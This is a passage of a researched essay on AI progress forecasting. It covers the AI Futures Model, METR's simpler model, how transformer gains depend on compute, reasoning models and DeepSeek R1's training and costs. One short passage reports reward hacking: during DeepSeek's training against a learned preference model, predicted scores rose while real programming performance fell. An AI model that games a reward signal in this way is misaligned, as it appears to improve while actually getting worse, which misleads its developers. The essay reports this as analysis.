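The *AI 2027* forecasters released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. In the model, AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The model correlates the parameters for how fast coding improves with those for how fast research taste improves. Some parameters affect progress both before and after AI automates coding.

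As a result, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur in the same runs. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, 17% of all runs accelerate so steeply that each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less than about 70% as long as the last, counting only improvements in research taste. Among runs that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%. A forecaster who saw such a coder in 2027 should therefore expect a faster takeoff, even if the early date didn't cause it.

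Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, isn't sure that the correlation has the right sign. He suggests that if human-level AI takes longer to arrive, the world will have accumulated far more chips by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast. This hardware overhang would link late arrival with fast takeoff, the opposite of what the simulation produces.

Once a run of the AI Futures Model has its parameters, the equations determine its path, so the model doesn't draw a breakthrough at a random date. Kokotajlo has raised the possibility of adding a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the trend, which would let a breakthrough happen during a run.

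### One parameter and twenty-one years

The model's first stage relies on the "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Changing this parameter alone could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

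The effect is large because the changes compound. Suppose the time horizon has to double 15 times, from five hours to about 80 working years, and the first doubling takes six months. If every doubling takes equally long, the process lasts 7.5 years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it lasts about 4 years, and if each takes 10% more, it lasts about 16 years.

In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this kind of accelerating curve in the earlier model behind *AI 2027*. In the example, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only five years, and AI's starting capability hardly matters. The earlier model also had a version labelled "exponential", but titotal pointed out that it accelerated too, because AI sped up research. The blogger also complained that the model was too complicated.

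The developers agreed that they should have explained the "exponential" version more clearly, and awarded titotal $500 for finding problems. They disagreed with titotal about complexity, arguing that a forecast should include their best guess about every relevant factor. But every added parameter needs a judgement about how it relates to the others. By METR's count, the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, or 528 pairs, while METR's simpler model has 8, or 28 pairs. A forecaster with that many pairs to judge in the larger model will probably treat most of them as independent by default.

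Thousands of random draws also can't reveal a flaw that every run shares. When the developers revised their model, the arrival of a superhuman coder under Lifland's median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The estimate fell partly because every run of the old model had failed to account properly for diminishing returns.

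### METR's simpler model

METR leaves out the time horizon and research taste. Its main equation is:

yearly software improvement = (human labour / share of tasks left to people)^α × compute^ζ × software efficiency^(1 − β)

As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't yet do. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In a second equation, the automated share of tasks rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%.

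METR is very uncertain about how steep this curve is. In its range, raising automation from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% would take between about 1,000 and about 240 million times more.

The simulation draws its inputs independently, but α and ζ are still dependent because METR draws their sum and labour's share of that sum. With a sum of 0.9, raising labour's share from 20% to 30% increases α from 0.18 to 0.27 and reduces ζ from 0.72 to 0.63.

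METR also assumes that training AI and running it become more efficient at the same rate, so its equations contain a common shock, like Whitfill and Wu's, even though the draws are independent. Running AI more efficiently has little effect in METR's model, because once AI can do a task, that task never holds up the rest.

The median run reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032. METR spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses. It also thinks testing the model against earlier data is probably infeasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

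The two most important inputs are β and the steepness of the automation curve. METR concludes that automation would have to be slow and β high for 99% automation to arrive after 2036. The probability of that combination depends on the assumption that the two inputs are independent. If slow automation and high β each had a 10% chance, both would occur in 1% of independent draws, but in 3.2% of draws from a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5. A positive correlation is plausible, because whatever makes research ideas hard to find might also make the last research tasks hard to automate.

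### Multiplying the steps

Treating related steps as unrelated can also make an outcome look far too unlikely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) divided the path to AI that transforms the economy into ten conditions. They gave a 60% chance to finding the necessary algorithms, 40% to AI that learns faster than people, 16% to running it cheaply enough and 46% to a massive expansion of chips and power. The other conditions were capable robots and the absence of disruptions such as war and regulation. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

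Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant each probability to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, which is the correct way to multiply them. The objection is that people rarely raise the later probabilities enough to account for that earlier success, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Suppose AI development is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and that each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Before anyone starts, each step has a 60% chance of success. Multiplying those five chances gives 7.8%, but the true chance that all five steps succeed is about 30%. Each success makes the easy case more likely, so if every earlier step has succeeded, the chance rises to 75% for the second step, 84% for the third, 88% for the fourth and 89% for the fifth. A forecaster who raised these later figures only to 65% would still get about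 11% for all five.

Success at one step can also make the next more likely. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, the 46% probability of expanding chips and power assumes that the world already has fast-learning AI that is cheap to run. Investors would then have an enormous incentive to build chip factories and power stations, so 46% may be too low. But success can make later steps less likely too. Powerful AI could provoke strict regulation or a conflict over chip supplies, and if the algorithms arrived in 2041, there would be little time to build the factories and power stations before 2043.

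The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%. If it were 75%, their product would be 5.6%, about 14 times the published figure. A simulation could make such adjustments more transparent by first drawing the difficulty of AI development, then drawing each step given that difficulty. It would still need a separate rule for cases where one success causes another, such as when cheap AI leads investors to build more chip factories.

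## Deep learning and the transformer: algorithms whose gains depend on compute

In September 2012 a large neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs, well ahead of older techniques. Its designers had trained it on a large set of labelled photographs, using graphics chips (GPUs) developed for video games. Many accounts date the deep learning revolution from that win, and training compute began to grow much faster at about that time. AlexNet therefore looks like a real example of a discovery on a particular date that moves algorithms and compute together, which most simulations leave out.

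### The bend in training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used to train 123 milestone AI systems. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months between 1952 and 2010, roughly the pace at which chips improved. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months, excluding a group of unusually large models. Over ten years, the old rate multiplies compute by about 50 and the new rate by about two million.

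Sevilla and colleagues found that the growth rate of compute changed between the two periods but its level did not noticeably jump, so a forecaster looking for a jump would have missed one of the most important changes in the history of AI.

The data also don't show exactly when the slope changed. Placing the break in 2010 gives a doubling time of 21.3 months before it and 5.6 months after; placing it in 2012 gives 19.6 and 5.7 months. Only seven systems in the collection date from the two years in between, too few to show whether compute growth sped up before or after AlexNet.

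AlexNet's size and its use of GPUs both had precedents. Researchers had built models at least as large since the early 2000s, and by 2010 they had networks with nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. A 2005 paper explained why GPUs would be useful for training large models, and another team trained an image-recognition network on them in 2006. Before AlexNet, deep networks had set records on handwritten digits and beaten every traditional method in a traffic-sign contest. Between 2009 and early 2012, the leading speech-recognition laboratories came to expect major advances from deep learning.

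AlexNet therefore looks more like the best-known result of several inputs that became ready at about the same time than like the cause of the change. The GPUs were a hardware overhang, since researchers could switch to them without waiting for a new kind of chip. The win may still have sped up the change by convincing companies that larger networks were worth paying for. That would be propagation through expectations, but it can't be distinguished in the compute data from growth that was already under way.

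A later break in the data shows that compute can jump without a new algorithm. Starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend predicted. Sevilla and colleagues think a drastic change in funding explains this. However, they first picked out these models by eye and only then found a statistical rule that matched their choice.

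### Why the transformer suits parallel chips

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Before then, the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks, especially LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. It needs the memory left by the 499th word to process the 500th, so it can't process both at once. A GPU contains thousands of small processors that can run in parallel, and many of them are idle while an LSTM works through a text in order.

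A transformer has no running memory of this kind. It compares each word with all the earlier words to calculate which of them matter, an operation called attention. During training the whole text is available, so the chip can do these calculations for every word at the same time, as a few very large matrix multiplications, which GPUs are extremely good at. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A 1,000-word passage needs about 500,000 comparisons between pairs of words, and a 2,000-word passage needs about two million.

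The transformer's speed advantage is larger in training than in deployment, because a deployed transformer still has to write its answers one word at a time.

Switching from an LSTM to a transformer could count as a common shock because the same change in design can raise both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an LSTM keeps a chip busy 10% of the time and a transformer keeps it busy 40% of the time. The same chips then perform four times as many operations in a month. If the transformer also needs only a tenth as many operations to reach the same performance, effective compute rises 40-fold. The fourfold increase is in training compute, and the tenfold increase is in algorithmic efficiency.

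The transformer may have attracted compute to language models without making total compute grow faster. Earlier work by Sevilla and others found that the number of parameters in language models (the values adjusted during training) began to double every four to eight months sometime between 2016 and 2018. Across AI as a whole, however, training compute for models of ordinary size grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2016.

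### Taking a transformer apart

An earlier study estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error.

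| Component | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Moving the step that keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | 1.87 times |
| A newer method of adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of encoding word order | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 times |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 times |

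None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once to recreate an early transformer, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted difference was 21.7-fold and the measured difference was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the engine. Judging the modern engine by this test would overrate it. A modeller who multiplies the gains from separate papers will likewise overestimate their combined effect.

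Other studies suggest gains of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), up to 3 times from better training data, and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these three gains together, and then by 7.9, gives about 76. The 22,000-fold estimate is roughly 290 times larger than what the small experiments can explain.

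### The gap that widens with compute

To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute, *C*:

LSTM: error − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: error − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can avoid, because text is never perfectly predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's avoidable error and about 19% of a transformer's. The difference compounds, so the extra compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer keeps growing.

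The experiments measure this difference in slope but don't explain it. One plausible reason is that an LSTM must compress everything it has read into its running memory, while a transformer can access earlier words directly. A larger model can make more use of that access. The slope was almost the same for early and modern transformers, and for transformers trained with SGD and AdamW, so the later refinements appear to help about as much at every scale.

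The table shows how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. The first two rows come from the fitted curves, and the last two come from extrapolating those curves far beyond the experiments.

| Compute in the transformer's training run | Extra compute an LSTM would need |
|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ operations | 7.9 times |
| About 3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 29 times |
| Typical of notable models in 2017 | about 77 times |
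| 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of 2023, with Chinchilla's rebalancing | about 1,300 times |

In 2022, DeepMind researchers built the Chinchilla model to test how a developer should divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI's 2020 Kaplan scaling law had favored putting most of it into size. With ten times more compute, a developer following that rule would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times more data. The Chinchilla team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Later researchers traced the earlier result partly to the small models in OpenAI's experiments.

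This correction required no new network design, and its value depends heavily on scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, rebalancing saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations, because the two rules give nearly the same balance at that scale. It cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.9 at 10²¹ operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²².

They estimate a total gain of 3,360 times at the 2023 budget. Moving from LSTMs to transformers that follow the Kaplan rule contributes a factor of 352, rebalancing contributes 3.7, and everything whose value doesn't depend on scale contributes about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

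The growth rates also rise with scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as algorithmic progress of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. A revised version of the Gundlach paper gives lower figures of 2.1 times a year along the path that notable models followed and about 1.35 times a year (20-fold over ten years) for a run of 10¹⁶ operations. Chips following Moore's law would have improved 32-fold in those ten years, so someone training small models may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

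### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times larger than the compute in the biggest of these experiments, so a small error in either slope produces a very large error in the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the slopes 25% smaller or larger while holding the results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without holding those results fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case, so that finding is much more certain than the estimated total of 3,360.

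The LSTM slope is the least reliable number. Researchers spent years learning to scale transformers well but never put as much effort into LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long believed that SGD was much worse than Adam (the method on which AdamW is based) for training transformers, until a 2025 paper found settings that nearly eliminated the difference. Several earlier studies also found that changing a network's design hardly affected its slope, although one on speech found steeper slopes for transformers than for LSTMs.

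Other estimates of the gain from the transformer lend some support to the middle of the range. One is about 60 times, and another is 20 to 50 times for runs of around 10¹⁹ operations, close to the 77 times that the fitted curves imply for 2017. Those studies don't test the much larger gap at 2023 budgets. Testing it would require training an enormous LSTM, which nobody is likely to do.

The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, but for many models nobody knows whether they did. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models spread, and tests no changes to the training data. It counts operations rather than time, so it leaves out any gain from the transformer using more of the chip's capacity.

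### Progress without a discovery

If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, researchers can measure steady algorithmic progress in years when nobody invents anything. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the laboratory's compute budget grows tenfold every two years, the measured advantage doubles every two years, even though nobody improves either design.

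| Year | Compute in the training run | Compute the old design would need | Measured gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 times |
| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 times |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 8 times |
| 6 | 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²² | 16 times |

Algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 41% a year for six years. If the laboratory had kept its budget at 10¹⁸, the gain would have stayed at twofold. Comparing each year's model with the new design instead of the old one would have shown no algorithmic progress after year 0.

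Gundlach and colleagues show that the same thing happens with real designs. They imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. The developer's algorithms improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Part of the trend in algorithmic efficiency may therefore only reflect the growth of compute, which has increased by a factor of about 4.1 a year among notable models. Forecasters who extend the trend usually assume that researchers will keep making discoveries at the old rate.

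Most published estimates can't detect the difference. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and modelled capability as:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with a shared training recipe but models of different sizes. They then calculated how fast *b* had risen at the frontier, and concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to 50-fold.

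The equation assumes that a better algorithm adds the same amount at every scale. Ho and colleagues warn that algorithms might also raise *k*, which could make progress faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹. They didn't have enough data to test this. The newest of their three model families, LLaMA 3.1, has the lowest *k* rather than the highest (0.12, against 0.18 and 0.20), but they distrust that figure and couldn't explain it.

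*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) mentions a possible explanation for the low *k*. Meta trained every LLaMA 3 model on the same amount of text, so the larger models had relatively little data for their size. This would make extra compute look less useful than it is. If this is the cause, the low *k* reflects how Meta divided its budget and isn't evidence against scale-dependent progress.

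### When compute stops growing

A model that simply multiplies algorithms by compute can freeze one and let the other keep growing. If gains depend on scale, this no longer works. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual formula with a deliberately extreme alternative:

capability = (the smaller of algorithms and compute) × compute

Suppose compute is 100. If algorithms are at 50, both formulas give a capability of 5,000. If algorithms then improve to 1,000, the usual formula gives 100,000, but the extreme one gives only 10,000 because algorithmic gains beyond 100 can't be used with that much compute. Under the extreme formula, doubling compute to 200 would then quadruple capability to 40,000, because it would also raise the usable level of algorithms to 200. This is the reverse of a hardware overhang, since the better algorithms exist before the compute needed to use them.

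In that situation, automating AI research wouldn't cause a software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would no longer raise capability, so the core feedback loop in the 2026 calibration would fall to zero, and the slower loops through chip purchases would matter more. Real algorithms are surely somewhere between the two formulas, but even partial scale dependence undermines the calibration's assumption that algorithms and compute are interchangeable.

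This dependence on compute also makes good ideas harder to recognise. An improvement whose gains grow quickly with compute may look minor in a small trial, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that one could even make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory short of compute might test such an idea and discard it. This supports the more pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models.

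A compute stall would therefore slow algorithms in two ways. Researchers would discover less because they would run fewer and smaller experiments, and their existing ideas would yield smaller gains than on larger machines. Whitfill and colleagues model the loss of experiments, assuming that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic research. On an estimate for OpenAI, algorithmic efficiency then grows about 0.95 times as fast as that compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of algorithms halves too, so progress of 3.5 times a year drops to about 1.9 times. They apply this to METR's time horizon, which grew at a steady exponential rate between 2019 and 2025, as did OpenAI's compute. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If researchers' labour also matters and keeps growing at its old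 rate, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45%.

The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays 80% reliability on those tasks by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was five years away takes ten.

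These delays could be too short. In the two model families that Whitfill and colleagues tested, the benefit of extra compute seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. When the forecast includes this, the delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two. Scale-dependent algorithms wouldn't necessarily add to the delays, since the forecasting model already ties the whole trend to compute. They would matter more if AI researchers learned to make discoveries with very few experiments, because those discoveries might still need larger training runs to produce gains.

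The forecast could also be much too pessimistic. It assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion, and it depends on the time horizon having grown at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, and they note that METR saw a possible speed-up in the time horizon that year. If growth in compute didn't speed up too, something else was raising capability, and a forecast based on compute alone would miss it.

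Cunningham and colleagues raise a different objection to the whole argument from scale dependence. Perhaps algorithms have favoured large training runs because laboratories expected their budgets to keep growing, so nobody had much reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed budget or that only work with far more compute than anyone had. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to improve small runs, as many university groups already do. An AI told to improve itself on fixed chips would have the same reason.

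Some evidence supports this reply. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. AlexNet was small by later standards, so researchers kept finding savings at a fixed, modest level of performance even while the field focused on larger systems. But this rate is slower than most estimates for frontier models, and image recognition may differ from language. We also can't infer from past rates at small scale how much faster progress would be if the best-funded laboratories had to work at that scale.

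## Reasoning models and DeepSeek R1: did one method move every driver?

The transformer made large training runs more worthwhile. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, also made it worthwhile to spend more compute on each answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and may check its work or start again as it goes. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1's performance kept improving with more training in this kind of reasoning and with more time spent on each question.

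One method could move several drivers. Algorithmic efficiency rises because a laboratory gets more capability from the same pre-training. Demand for inference compute rises because users get better answers by paying for longer ones. Deployment also rises if the answers become reliable enough for companies to give AI jobs that it couldn't do before.

### Learning from answers that software can check

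OpenAI kept most details of o1's training secret, but DeepSeek published a similar method with R1 in January 2025. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it works on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as maths problems. Software compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the program it wrote against tests, so nobody has to write worked solutions for the model to copy.

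*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and each correct answer earns a reward. DeepSeek then scores every answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that already gets some answers right, which takes a lot of pre-training.

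DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any worked solutions. During training, its accuracy on the AIME, an American school maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek didn't reward length. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and both length and accuracy jumped. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%, so extra inference compute increased capability without further training.

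This kind of training also consists largely of running the model. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. So anything that makes a model cheaper to run also makes it cheaper to train this way, which links two drivers that Cunningham and colleagues treat as separate.

The method works less well when software can't check the answer. For general requests, DeepSeek used a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. When this training went on too long, the predicted scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so DeepSeek limited it to the last 400 training steps. The method therefore widens the range of useful tasks mainly in subjects like maths and programming.

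### Capability: the break in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The rate increased by roughly 90%, but the increase seems to have started five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

Epoch AI took the 17 models that had the highest score when they came out, between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. When Epoch AI repeated this on random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimated dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and 90% of the estimated speed-ups fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times. The acceleration is much better established than its date, though even the latest date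 in the range is before the release of o1-preview.

Requiring the lines to meet may have made the date too early. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the best fit uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them. Epoch AI later put the slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other on 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out. Extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024, so a fit that doesn't allow a jump could place the change months before it happened.

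But the scores of non-reasoning models also suggest an earlier speedup. In the same data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to April 2024, and then by 10 points in the next 11 months. Reasoning training can't easily explain the gains from models released before September 2024. The slow first year might partly reflect error in GPT-4's score, which has an uncertainty range of about nine points, or how far ahead GPT-4 was when it came out. Reasoning models probably account for the jump in September 2024 and much of the later growth, but not the whole acceleration.

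Epoch AI also warns that several changes came within a few months of each other. Laboratories spent more compute on each answer, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. The index can't separate the effects of these changes.

The index also can't show how general the improvement was, because it reduces each model to a single number, a simplification Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the index, METR's time horizon and a set of maths tests, all of which rely heavily on maths or programming. It found none in WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. However, WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change could easily go undetected.

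### Training compute: smaller final runs, larger research budgets

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on maths and science tests as they would have from about ten times more pre-training compute. It suggests that roughly half of the benefit came from the training and the rest from longer answers. A forecaster who counts the whole tenfold gain as training efficiency and then adds the benefit of longer answers would count that benefit twice.

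Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates how such a gain could shrink a training budget. In its example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million for the later stages. With the new methods, a developer could match that performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on the later stages.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, and estimates it at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Following the earlier pattern of GPT models would have required about 10²⁷, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Capabilities Index. In the 2026 calibration, 2.7 times more compute adds 6.5 points. At that rate, a 12-point gain would otherwise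 have taken about 6.6 times more compute.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI chose a smaller run because it was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, experiments and training data to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at final training runs would have concluded that better algorithms had reduced OpenAI's need for compute, even though its total research use was growing quickly.

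The saving may also be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that laboratories are increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further increases would then require much more compute in total. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts for this reason that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The index was still rising at 14 points a year in mid-2026, so the faster pace has outlasted the early stage in which reasoning training used very little compute.

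### Inference: longer answers, then cheaper ones

OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, as *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports. Customers also paid for the reasoning steps, although they couldn't read them. DeepSeek launched R1 four months later at $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output. The table applies these prices to an invented task with a 1,000-token question and a 500-token answer.

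| Model's price | Reasoning tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | none | 4.5 cents |
| o1-preview | 10,000 | 64.5 cents |
| R1 | 10,000 | 2.4 cents |

Reasoning makes the task 14 times more expensive at o1-preview's price, but R1 does the task with reasoning for less than it would have cost without. Prices include profits and discounts, so they are a rough guide to compute, but they show why spending needn't rise in proportion to tokens.

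It is much less clear how much of the world's compute moved to inference as a result. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or customers. Reasoning models existed for only the last few months of that year, so the figure is a useful baseline. A comparable breakdown for 2025 would show whether inference took a larger share, but the laboratories don't routinely publish one. Even if the share did grow, the cause could be more users rather than longer answers.

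### Deployment: coding agents in 2025

A direct effect on deployment seems most likely in programming, because tests can check the work both during training and when a customer uses the product. In February 2025, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alongside a preview of Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code in a programmer's own files. Claude Code's general release followed in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude Code's revenue was running at more than $500 million a year and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

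This growth came five months to a year after o1-preview, so it looks more like the method's effects spreading over time than an immediate effect. Developers also had to build tools that let models search files, run commands and recover from errors. Anthropic's models were already popular with programmers before they could reason at length. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an ordinary Claude model from October 2024.

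Wide use of AI tools also doesn't prove that they are useful. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and allowed AI tools on about half of the tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed AI had made them faster. The trial shows that companies could adopt coding agents quickly before the agents clearly raised output. It doesn't show that coding agents were useless in 2025, because it covered a small group and early versions of the technology.

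### What DeepSeek's figures covered

DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reported that V3 had cost about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying the hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of R1 until September 2025.

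| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3 later stages | 124,000 | $0.25 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1, including its training examples | 46,000 | $0.09 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

The V3 figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, as DeepSeek stated at the time. The R1 figures leave out pilot runs on a smaller model. None of these figures includes salaries or the cost of buying the chips. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what share of its research compute went to final runs. If it was 10%, which is one estimate of OpenAI's share in 2024, the compute bill would be about $59 million.

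V3's cost advantage over rivals was also exaggerated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which would make V3 perhaps five or ten times cheaper rather than fifty times.

The chip hours themselves are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of V3's design, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3 fits the known relationship between model size, data and compute.

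V3 also looks close to the trend in algorithmic efficiency when compared with GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. V3 scored 7 points higher, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about a sixth of the training compute. Converting the 7 points into compute and adding them to that saving gives a total gain of about 18-fold, or fivefold a year, slightly below the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. V3 looks far more exceptional next to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only six months older, because it scored 3 points higher with about an eighth of the compute. However, that comparison depends on a rough guess at Claude's compute and covers a very short period.

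Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly find many small efficiency gains, some twofold ones and, occasionally, tenfold ones. If so, the companies buying the most chips already expected algorithms to become much more efficient, and R1 may have surprised them less than it surprised shareholders.

### Nvidia's shares and the spending plans

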